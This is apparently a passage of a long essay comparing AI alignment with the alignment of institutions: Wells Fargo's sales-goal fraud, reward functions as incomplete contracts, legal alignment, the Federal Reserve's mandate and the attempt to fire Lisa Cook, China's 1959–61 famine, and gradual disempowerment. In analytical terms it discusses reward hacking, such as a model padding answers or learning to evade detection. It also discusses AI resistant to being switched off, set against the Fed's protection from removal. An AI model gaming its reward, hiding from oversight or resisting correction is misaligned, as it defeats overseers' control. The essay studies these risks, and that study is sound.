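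Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work. They also applied it to teachers, who may neglect whatever a test doesn't cover if their pay depends on test scores. Wells Fargo's independent directors reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 report quoted by the OCC, writing that the only definitive remedy was to use other measures of performance and stop exerting pressure through sales goals. A principal can also deliberately delegate to someone with a different objective, as some governments do with central banks.

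Real employees usually care which task they perform. If our employee values giving an hour of honest advice at $3, a $1 bonus for opening accounts will not get her to switch, but a $5 bonus or the threat of dismissal will. Wells Fargo also promoted managers who tolerated cheating and held them up as models. Over time, such a policy fills a company with people who are willing to go along with cheating, whatever the original staff were like.

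The model predicts neglect, but employees at Wells Fargo also committed forgery. Forgery becomes more likely when employees can't meet a target through honest work. Suppose a genuine sale takes an hour and a forged account takes 15 minutes. An employee with ten hours and a target of 13 accounts can meet it with nine genuine sales and four forgeries. If the bank treats all 13 as genuine and asks for 16 the next year, she has to forge at least eight, which leaves time for only eight genuine sales. The Community Bank's leaders likewise rarely considered that the sales on which they based new goals included fake ones.

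A machine that learns only from rewards has no equivalent of the flat wage, because it cannot learn from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. Modern language models are in a better position because they learn a great deal from text before anyone rewards them, and developers can limit how much the rewards then change them. The multitask result is a reason to be careful with strong rewards for whatever is easiest to measure.

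### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Wells Fargo's extra conditions made its instructions more precise but still incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield address this difficulty in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), where they argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract and ask what fills the gaps in contracts between people.

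Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She understands that her employer wants it intact, she knows that people disapprove of carelessness, and a court might hold her responsible for the damage. Courts also read unwritten terms into contracts, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that researchers try to build machines that can use such norms and institutions to fill gaps in their rewards.

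*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to large language models. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If one answer scores 3 and the other 2, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is, under the usual formula, e<sup>3</sup> / (e<sup>3</sup> + e<sup>2</sup>), or about 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

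The gaps appear where the score doesn't match what people want. If people often chose longer answers because they contained more useful information, the reward model may learn to favour length itself, and the language model will then pad its answers. Stańczak and colleagues also say that the model implicitly accepts or rejects the contract. This stretches the comparison with a worker, who can turn down a job and take another, because training changes a model without giving it that choice.

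People fill the gaps in contracts partly with their knowledge of customs and laws, and current language models have most of that knowledge. They can explain why a banker should not forge a signature, and they have read about far more customs and laws than any employee. Stańczak and colleagues find important weaknesses, such as a bias towards Western values and a tendency to keep outdated norms. For example, a model trained mainly on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional. These weaknesses come from incomplete or old knowledge, whereas the robot with the vase had no knowledge of customs or laws.

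However, people who know a norm don't always follow it. After the scandal, a former member of Wells Fargo's top management committee compared opening unauthorised accounts to "lying and stealing, which your mother taught you was really bad", according to the OCC. Thousands of employees did it anyway, though they had learned the same lesson and it was illegal. A language model doesn't have a mortgage or a manager who can dismiss it, so it may lack the employees' main reason to cheat. But training on a badly chosen reward could give it another reason, and researchers need experiments on how models acquire goals to find out when that happens.

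Courts have little direct power over an AI system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that, unlike companies, AI systems are not currently legal actors with rights and duties. A court can still hold a developer or user responsible, which gives them a reason to fill the gaps in the system's instructions. But the threat of liability doesn't affect the system's behavior until they change the system.

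### Law as a source of methods

Stańczak and colleagues conclude that AI developers should learn from the social, economic and legal arrangements that let people cooperate under incomplete contracts. Legal scholars have since developed this idea further. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that people who work on alignment overstate how peculiar it is to AI. They usually think of law as a way to penalise badly aligned systems. Boeglin wants developers to also use it to teach those systems, since statutes and court decisions record how people have solved similar problems.

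He gives the example of asking ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race is there that day, so the room costs $1,000, while an equally good hotel in nearby Indianapolis is much cheaper. ChatGPT can't tell from the request which hotel to book, because the user may or may not be going to the race.

Boeglin divides the difficulty into four parts and finds legal ideas for each. Control means keeping the assistant to its task, and agency law does this for human agents by limiting what they may do without authority. Orientation concerns whose wishes count. An agent owes loyalty to its principal, so the assistant should not choose a worse room because it earns OpenAI a higher commission. Divination means working out what the user wants, for which lawyers have rules of interpretation and assumptions about ordinary commercial practice.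 Ethics covers what the assistant should refuse to do even if the user wouldn't mind, such as blackmailing the hotelier to get a discount.

Kolt, Boeglin, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues survey the wider field of using law to align AI. Some researchers want AI systems to obey the content of the law. Others want them to use legal methods of interpretation when a rule is unclear, or to borrow legal structures for dealing with trust and delegation. Kolt and colleagues see public legitimacy as the main advantage of using law, because companies now write most of the rules for their own models, whereas democratic laws ideally come from an open process that citizens can influence. They leave hard questions open, including which country's law a system should follow and how to apply concepts such as criminal intent to a machine.

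This work makes a better case that AI alignment extends an old problem than LeCun's general appeal to the history of law did. Boeglin and his colleagues identify specific rules developers could use, and they do not need to assume that law has always worked well on companies.

One objection is that punishment deters only those who mind it. Stumpf had a career and a fortune to lose, and Wells Fargo wanted to grow. Developers could train an AI system to avoid penalties, but it might then learn to avoid detection, as the bank's employees did when they changed customers' contact details.

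Boeglin's idea of law as a coach largely avoids this objection, because a system could learn what the law requires without fearing it. Kolt and colleagues similarly describe a system that would not commit fraud when marketing a product, even if fraud law did not apply to it. They list both technical measures and legal sanctions as ways to enforce compliance, and they also want governments to keep regulating the companies. This is a good answer for the content of the rules. But Boeglin counts penalties among the law's means of control, and those are the hardest part to transfer. If training does not make a system law-abiding, people cannot rely on deterrence and will have to retrain it or switch it off.

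The other objection is that a legal act can still be harmful. Besides forging accounts, Wells Fargo employees persuaded customers to open accounts that the employees knew the customers did not need. In its admission, the bank distinguished this unethical selling from the unlawful conduct. An AI salesperson that strictly obeyed the law might never forge a signature, but it could still persuade thousands of people to open a second savings account they did not need.

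Kolt and colleagues accept the point, calling legal alignment a "lower bound" that should work together with other methods. A lower bound would have been valuable at Wells Fargo because it would have ruled out the forgeries and secret transfers. Boeglin's version could go further, because the law includes duties of loyalty and good faith as well as prohibitions. A system that owed such a duty to the customer would have to advise against the useless account. But a bank employee's principal is normally the bank, and a bank that deployed an AI salesperson would have the same reason to want it to be loyal to the bank.

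## Central banks as institutions that mostly follow their mandate

LeCun's view that law can align powerful institutions is most convincing for central banks. The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, controls the country's short-term interest rates. When it raises them, loans cost more, so people and companies spend less and prices rise more slowly, but some workers lose their jobs. A small group of experts therefore has great power over the economy, and since the 1980s it has mostly used that power for the purposes Congress set.

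### The mandate and how Congress enforces it

The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* reproduces the one sentence of law that states those purposes. The Fed must keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run potential, to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Congress added the sentence in 1977, after debating more ambitious proposals. According to the Richmond Fed (2011), Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that an earlier employment law had been "conveniently ignored". He wanted explicit employment goals, government jobs if the country missed those goals, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy.

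The Fed's mandate doesn't define "maximum employment" or "stable prices", so like any other contract it has gaps, which the Fed fills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) explains that since 2012 the Fed has defined stable prices as 2% inflation a year. An agent that chooses its own measure of success could choose an easy one, but the 2% goal is public and precise, and the Fed can't fake the result because the Commerce Department compiles the price index.

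The Federal Reserve's *What is the basic legal framework that determines the conduct of monetary policy?* describes a system in which the law sets the Fed's goals, the Fed chooses how to pursue them, and it is accountable to Congress and the public. The president nominates the Fed's seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered 14-year terms, so one seat normally falls vacant every two years, and the president can remove a governor early only "for cause". The governors set interest rates together with five presidents of the regional banks (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and this committee publishes a statement after each meeting. The Fed also reports to Congress twice a year, and its chair testifies there.

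Congress can change the mandate by passing a law. This is closer than a fine is to LeCun's picture of an engineer changing a machine's objective, though officials still have to carry out the new mandate. The governors earn a fixed salary whatever happens to inflation or jobs, so unlike Wells Fargo's bankers, they have no bonus encouraging them to focus on whichever goal is easier to measure.

### Why a government might appoint someone who disagrees with it

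Economists have a standard model of why elected politicians hand interest rates to somebody else. Society's loss, which it wants to keep as small as possible, is

loss = inflation² + w × (output − 4)²

Here output is the percentage by which the economy produces more than normal. People would like it to be 4% above normal, and *w* is the weight they put on output compared with inflation. Output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected. Workers agree their wages in advance, so if prices then rise faster than they foresaw, labour becomes cheap and companies hire more:

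output = inflation − expected inflation

Suppose *w* is 1 and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe this and the government keeps its promise, the loss is 0 + 16 = 16. If the government instead creates 2% inflation, output rises by 2% and the loss is only 4 + 4 = 8, so it breaks the promise. People learn to expect 2%, but then the government does best by creating 3%. Expected and actual inflation match only at 4%, where the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. Output is then normal, and the loss is 16 + 16 = 32.

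In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (1985) showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's *w* is 0.25, she does not want inflation above 1%, and people know it, so inflation is 1% and output is normal. By society's own weights, the loss is 1 + 16 = 17. People get more of what they want from this banker than from one who shares their objective, because they can believe her promise of low inflation.

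Appointing a banker who dislikes inflation has a drawback when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose that, after wages are set, an oil shortage cuts output by 5% or a good harvest raises it by 5%, with equal probability. Allowing more inflation would soften the fall in output from an oil shortage, but this banker will allow less than others would.

| Banker's *w* | Average inflation | Inflation after the oil shortage | Output after the oil shortage | Society's average loss |
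|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6.5% | −2.5% | 44.5 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 2% | −4% | 34 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −5% | 41 |

A banker who cares only about inflation leaves the economy to absorb the whole shock. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Bigger shocks make a heavy weight on inflation more harmful. If they moved output by more than about 9%, society would do better with a banker who shared its weights than with one whose *w* was 0.25.

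Lars Svensson proposed a different solution in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government appoints a banker with society's weights but gives her an inflation target below the rate it really wants. In this example, a target of −4% would cancel the temptation. Inflation would average zero, the bank would respond to shocks as society prefers, and the average loss would fall to 28.5. But the public would have to trust a bank that missed its target almost every year.

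Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, show that a central banker who dislikes inflation, as Rogoff proposed, can still be useful. If wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts, the temptation to inflate varies from year to year, and a single target can't cancel it. The government would need a different instruction for each situation. When it can't write them all, such a banker helps limit the temptation that remains.

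An AI developer could likewise offset a known error by giving a system an objective that differs from what people want. The developer would have to know the direction and rough size of the error. Rogoff could calculate both because his model economy has two goals and one policy instrument.

### The inflation record

In the model, an independent, inflation-averse central bank lowers inflation without changing average output. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found roughly this pattern among industrial countries in 1993. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. On average, about a tenth of the world's central banks face political pressure, which is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. None of this proves that independence lowers inflation, because voters who hate inflation may both demand an independent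 bank and punish politicians who let prices rise.

The Fed's worst failure since the Second World War was the inflation of the 1970s. President Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, although the governors already had long terms and protection from dismissal. The 1977 mandate didn't stop inflation either, which reached almost 15% in early 1980. Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979, brought it below 4% by the end of 1982 by letting interest rates approach 20%. He worked under the same law as his predecessor, so the change owed more to him than to the mandate's wording.

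Unemployment rose above 10% during Volcker's campaign against inflation. In the model, a stricter central banker lowers inflation without raising unemployment, because everyone knows her preferences immediately. But Americans in 1980 had heard many promises about inflation, and they believed Volcker's only after a deep recession.

The Fed failed again in 2021 and 2022. Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021, but officials thought the rise would be temporary and left interest rates near zero until March 2022. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% that June. The Fed could not have prevented the part caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Officials then raised rates above 5%, and inflation fell most of the way back without a jump in unemployment. The Fed took about a year to begin correcting its mistake, which is quick compared with 14 years at Wells Fargo. Its officials had misjudged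 the economy rather than pursued a different goal, and they could not hide the mistake because inflation figures came out every month.

### The attempt to remove a governor

The model also shows why politicians might want to dismiss a good central banker. Suppose people expect 1% inflation because they trust her. A government that replaces her with someone who weighs inflation against output as it does can create 2.5% inflation, which raises output by 1.5% and reduces society's loss from 17 to 12.5. But people soon expect 4% inflation, and the loss rises to 32. A president with an election next year may still want the short-term gain. The long terms and the limits on dismissal are meant to prevent such a replacement.

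Donald Trump tested those limits on 25 August 2025, when he told Fed governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denied the allegations and, according to the Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), called them a pretext to remove her because she "refused to bow to political pressure" over interest rates.

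The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on 29 June 2026 that Cook could stay in office while she challenged her removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority upheld the governors' for-cause protection and required the president to give notice and a hearing before removing one. The government had argued that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct or competence, and that courts cannot review the president's judgement, but the majority rejected both claims. It said the threshold for cause must be substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It did not fully define "cause" or decide whether the allegations were true.

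On the same day, the court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. This left the Fed as the only exception, and even that may not be secure. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* quotes a former Treasury official who thought it "remains to be seen" how a second attempt to fire a Fed governor would fare. *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Trump promised "appropriate action immediately".

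The Fed had other defences besides the law. Trump's Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating two buildings. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped it after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to succeed Powell. Powell then apparently decided to remain as an ordinary governor, which kept Trump from filling another seat. If one justice had voted differently, or if Cook had resigned, Trump would probably have gained more control over interest rates.

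The Fed governors' protection from removal is in tension with Russell's proposal that machines should always let people switch them off. Congress made governors hard to remove because it expected presidents to be tempted to remove them for the wrong reasons. Most safety researchers would be alarmed by an AI system that its users could dismiss only for cause, after a hearing. But Congress can still abolish the governors' protection by an ordinary law, so the Fed can resist an impatient president but not Congress. Critics can fairly reply that the protection also reduces voters' influence over interest rates.

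### An AI as well behaved as the Fed

Raymond Douglas (2025) wrote in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that people are "less than perfect" at making institutions corrigible, meaning open to correction. An anonymous commenter thought he was claiming that institutions are harder to align than AI, and objected that he had chosen the wrong comparison. A chatbot is easier to supervise than the Fed, but the Fed is also far more powerful, so a fair test would compare the Fed with an AI that could do its whole job.

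The commenter argued that the Fed would do well in this test. Congress can give it a short goal, and it will "basically follow the goal within legal, ethical, safe bounds". If engineers built an AI that replaced the Fed and was just as open to correction, people would say they had solved alignment. The commenter later admitted misreading Douglas, who meant only that institutions pose similar problems, but the argument doesn't depend on the misreading. It is a good reply to anyone who cites the failures of institutions as proof that people have never aligned anything powerful.

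The commenter still thought institutions might be harder to align than AI. Researchers can't inspect the brains of a central bank's staff as they can inspect a model, or run tests on a copy of the bank. They also have no equivalent of the training that gradually adjusts a model's parameters. With an AI central bank, engineers could simulate a thousand oil shortages before letting it set a real interest rate.

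None of these advantages replaces what the Fed's staff contribute. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions stay aligned with people partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on human workers, who use their own judgement and can refuse orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an institution without it. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) calls such restraints "implicit guardrails". By this argument, the Fed behaves well partly because its officials have consciences, reputations to protect, and colleagues who may vote against them. If twelve copies of one AI model sat on the committee, they would probably all make the same mistake.

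The Fed's staff can't be the whole reason it mostly follows its mandate, because Wells Fargo's employees also had careers and consciences, and thousands of them cheated. The Fed also has fixed pay, statistics compiled by others, and public decisions. A government could keep the outside statistics and public decisions for an AI. But when Trump put pressure on the Fed, its independence depended partly on Lisa Cook's refusal to leave and Jerome Powell's decision to stay.

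The Fed's limited powers also account for some of its good record. It can cause a recession, but it cannot levy taxes, command police or design weapons. An AI that could only set interest rates would have the same limits, so the commenter's comparison still holds for it. The comparison is much less reassuring about an AI with wider powers, because nobody knows how the Fed would behave with them.

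Douglas also told the commenter that replacing the Fed with an aligned AI would move the problem to whoever or whatever the AI was aligned with. If that was an institution, people would still have to align it. If it was some combination of everyone's preferences, somebody would have to work out how to combine them, including how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. Congress left that tradeoff open in 1977, and the Fed's officials still settle it by voting.

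## China's famine of 1959–61 and what makes states correct themselves

A government with more power than the Fed and fewer restraints can do far more harm. Between 1959 and 1961, famine killed 16.5 to 45 million people in rural China, more than any other famine in history, under a government that had come to power promising to end famines. Yet Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside kept enough grain, on average, to feed everyone who lived there.

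### How the state collected grain

By the late 1950s, the government controlled how people grew, distributed and ate food. About 80% of the population worked in agriculture, on collective farms that paid no wages. Villagers could not store their own grain or move elsewhere, and they ate in communal kitchens. Each autumn, the state took its share of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for imported industrial equipment and fill its reserves. The rest had to last the village until the next harvest.

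The government set each region's quota at the start of the year. It estimated how much the region would grow, subtracted what the people there needed for food and seed, and aimed to take the rest. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the estimate usually relied on figures at least two years old. If the new harvest was poor, the collective still had to deliver the full quota.

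Meng and colleagues use an example to show how this rule can starve the most productive region. Two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The government expects a poor harvest one year in five and sets fixed quotas of 106 tons from region A and 29 tons from region B so that everyone gets the same amount on average.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
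| Left after the quotas | 144 | 141 | 135 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left after the same quotas | 94 | 107 | 135 |
| Equal shares of the poor harvest | 112 | 112 | 112 |

In the poor year, the country grows 336 tons, more than the 300 it needs, but people in region A go hungry. Region A grows the most, so it loses the most tons when harvests drop 20%, but its quota stays the same.

Inflated harvest reports make the shortage worse. Suppose region A's officials exaggerated its past harvests by 10%. The government would then expect 264 tons from the region instead of 240. By the same rule, it would raise the quota to about 122 tons and leave the region only 78 tons in a poor year.

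China's leaders blamed the famine partly on this kind of exaggeration by local officials. Meng and colleagues agree that it could have added to the shortage, but they think rigid quotas were necessary to produce the pattern of deaths. A government that adjusted its quotas after each harvest would have noticed the missing grain.

### What the study found

Meng and colleagues examined 19 provinces with 77% of China's population. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day. The researchers estimate that the population needed 804 calories a day to avoid mass deaths and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development. The 804 figure seems very low for months of survival, but the average exceeded even 1,871, so some rural areas must have had far less food than others.

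The areas that grew the most grain per person had higher death rates in the first two years of the famine, although one would expect them to suffer least. Officials had exaggerated harvests, so the researchers reconstructed the true harvests from weather, growing conditions, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties, since a severe famine leaves fewer people born around that time. Again, the counties with better conditions for growing grain had suffered more.

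The researchers then estimated how much grain the government would have expected each province to produce, based on the harvest two years earlier and past growth. Between 1954 and 1964, death rates were higher where the actual harvest fell further below this estimate. From what they call a rough calculation, they conclude that the quota system explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. That leaves more than half to other causes. For example, officials had moved farm workers into industry, and some collected grain more aggressively to advance their careers.

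Estimates of the death toll differ widely. The demographer Ansley Coale put it at 16.5 million in 1981, and Judith Banister put it at 30 million in 1987. The historian Frank Dikötter, who worked in newly opened local archives, estimated 45 million in 2010. Many deaths went unrecorded, so researchers have to decide how many to add, and then subtract the deaths that would have occurred without a famine. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll over three years by about 2 million.

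### Why the leaders acted late

Local officials could keep grain for their villages or themselves by underreporting harvests, or improve their chances of promotion by overreporting them. A purge in 1957 had also removed many able officials, including statisticians. Mao Zedong and his followers refused to believe reports of low production. Some leaders argued that if harvests really were falling, the cause was weak enforcement of collective farming.

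The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in Lushan in July 1959. Meng and colleagues know of no other top leader who did so. Mao had Peng dismissed, and that autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before. About seven men made almost all procurement decisions. Bengio wanted to prevent this kind of concentrated power.

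Deaths peaked in early 1960, but the government did not respond systematically until that summer. It sent city workers back to their villages, cut urban rations, and let families cook their own food and grow sweet potatoes for themselves. In 1961 it finally sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. The quota system otherwise changed little, but the smaller share left villages a margin for error.

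The correction took about two years from Peng's warning, compared with 14 years at Wells Fargo. Two years was still much too slow, because correction time has to be judged against how quickly the harm grows, and people can starve within weeks.

The delay suggests that states correct a harm only when the people in charge learn of it and have a reason to act. China's leaders made it difficult for themselves to learn of the famine by punishing people who brought bad news. Peng's warning shows that information alone was not enough, and the leaders had little reason to fear the villagers, who could not vote them out.

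### Elections and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a free press. The government and the public learn from newspapers that people are starving, and ministers who want to be re-elected have to respond. Sen contrasted China with India, which suffered a major famine in Bengal in 1943 under British rule but none on that scale after independence.

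Critics have cited Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these were weak democracies or that too few people died for either case to count as a major famine. Both replies may be fair, but they make the claim harder to test, because its truth then depends on how one defines "democracy" and "major famine."

The effect of elections is also difficult to separate from that of economic policy. According to Meng and colleagues, more than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. All three were also dictatorships. A rigid quota could cause hunger in a democracy too, though an opposition party would have good reason to expose it.

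Sen recognised that India's democracy did much less about everyday malnutrition than about famine, because malnutrition kills people steadily without making headlines. Elections and a free press have also not yet produced a lasting fall in the emissions that cause climate change. They seem to work best against sudden, visible harms.

### States that can do without their people

China's leaders changed course without facing an election, probably in part because they needed the peasants. Hungry farm workers produced less in 1960, which left less grain for the state, and the countryside was the Communist Party's main base of support. This suggests a second condition for correction, that the state depends on the people it harms.

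Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence largely explains why states serve their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, we should expect governments that need less from their people to treat them worse.

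Oil-rich states offer a partial test. Their governments can live on oil revenue, which takes few workers to produce, instead of taxing the population. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, rating each from 0 to 10 for democracy. It accounted for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and each state's democracy score five years earlier. A state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

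The estimated effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. It would lose 0.93 points within five years if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people, did not reduce democracy.

Ross also tested how oil might have this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. This supports the idea that dependence on taxpayers matters, but suggests that taxation is only a small part of the explanation. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces.

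The main difficulty is that oil states differ from others in many ways that a statistical analysis may not account for, such as their colonial history. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself as its oil exports rise and fall. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he did this. Oil may still matter, because a country's reliance on it often changes too slowly for this comparison to show much over 27 years. But the evidence that oil causes dictatorship is much weaker than the main result suggests.

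Latin America does not fit the pattern either. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic than their neighbours. Its dictatorships were also more likely to become democracies if they had oil. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) makes the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. This fits Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one.

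### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will make most states less dependent on their people than any oil state is now. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence that requires no sudden takeover by machines. Their argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states depend on human labour.

In the next step, AI replaces this labour. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and they pay for much of what consumers buy. If AI does most of the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge may also lose to competitors that don't, so even people who dislike the change will feel pressure to go along with it.

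If AI did most jobs, a state would have less reason to invest in its people. Suppose a state today spends $10 billion on schools, which raises wages by $40 billion. With a 30% tax, it gets back $12 billion, so the schools pay for themselves. If AI meant that the same schools raised wages by only $5 billion, the state would get back $1.5 billion. It would no longer have a fiscal reason to fund the schools, though voters may still want them.

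AI could also replace police, soldiers and officials. Oil states still need people for these jobs. This gives their citizens some protection, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and an unpopular ruler has to worry about a coup. Automated forces would remove that protection. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and state cannot be relied on to correct one another. If people lose their wages, the state could support them by taxing AI companies. This would solve the immediate problem but make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence elections, laws and public opinion.

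In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in how society develops. In the worst one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. All of this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. One might collect taxes, another cut a factory's costs, and a third write popular videos, without any of them seeking power for itself.

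### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts one of the paper's main points, that cultures have had to keep people productive and alive, a limit that disappears if AI makes human labour obsolete. But it argues that the convincing versions of the argument require either misaligned AI or a small group of people taking power. People whose AI systems serve them faithfully can ask those systems to manage their investments and warn them when they are about to lose control.

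Supporters of the argument reply that most AI systems will work for companies and government agencies, whose interests differ from those of the individuals nominally in charge. They compare these individuals to the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has no real say in how much they collect or how they spend it. The comparison is weak because British kings lost much of their power in open conflict rather than through an unnoticed drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II.

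Investments would not protect everyone either. Many people own very little, and someone who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on if she loses them, unlike a worker who loses her savings. She depends on the state to protect her property, and the state may have little need for her.

According to *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post defending the argument, some alignment researchers respond to the problem by leaving it to future aligned AI. This could work if the AI gives good advice and powerful people want to follow it, but China's leaders ignored an accurate warning from Peng in 1959.

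*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper depends on institutions being aligned well enough now to correct themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say they do not think institutions fully satisfy people's wishes. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that institutions serve people better because they depend on human labour. The famine is consistent with that claim, but the state's dependence on peasants' labour did little to protect them before millions had died.

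The same post describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that extends the argument. In Sahoo's account, people hand decisions to AI because it is more efficient, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and find it increasingly hard to resist handing over more. This would make a late correction harder even if everyone eventually agreed it was necessary.

A more basic complaint is that the argument has too little evidence. A reader of the LessWrong version wanted Kulveit and colleagues to describe more concrete scenarios and make more empirical claims like the one about oil states. The criticism is fair, especially since the evidence from oil states is disputed. No country has replaced most of its workers and soldiers, so the strongest version of the argument remains a prediction.

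Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people will fight back, whereas gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. These scenarios, he says, include feedback that increases the danger but none that reduces it. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

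Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance, but expected companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it and AI-equipped states to suppress it. Jedlička is right that they give it too small a role, since past governments have often faced strikes and revolts over much smaller changes, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. Its chances are probably best early on, while a strike can still stop a factory and a government still needs soldiers. Neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues can say how long that period would last.

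### Obedient AI and unaccountable states

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI alignment could succeed while the alignment of institutions gets worse. Engineers could build systems that follow instructions perfectly, and governments and companies could use them to replace employees who sometimes refuse orders. Neither LeCun nor Russell considered in 2019 that solving one problem could make the other harder.

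The famine shows how AI could affect both conditions for correction. Satellites and AI systems could have measured the 1959 harvest within weeks, without relying on officials who feared for their careers. This would have removed much of the delay and confusion behind the quotas, though Mao could still have rejected the figures.

But AI systems that strictly enforced the state's rules might also have caused deaths. During the famine, the authorities sometimes ignored illegal food trading and let peasants eat unripe crops from the fields, which helped people survive until the next harvest. If machines had also done the farming, villagers' deaths would not have reduced the next year's harvest, and the government would have had one less reason to help them. Elections could still give a government a reason to help, as long as voters could remove it even if its police and army no longer needed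 any of them to serve.

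## Kasparov's game against the World and the abilities of organisations

LeCun called companies and governments "super-human entities", and Russell said the fossil-fuel industry had outwitted the rest of humanity. If organisations are more intelligent than any person, people have lived alongside something like a superintelligent AI for centuries. Arbital tests this idea with a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played in 1999 against anyone who wanted to join the other side.

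### Four months of chess

Microsoft hosted the game on its MSN website. Kasparov made a move every 48 hours, and his opponents, the World Team, had 24 hours to choose a reply. Four coaches aged 14 to 19, all strong players, each recommended a move. People could vote for one of these moves or suggest their own, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999). The World Team then played the move with the most votes.

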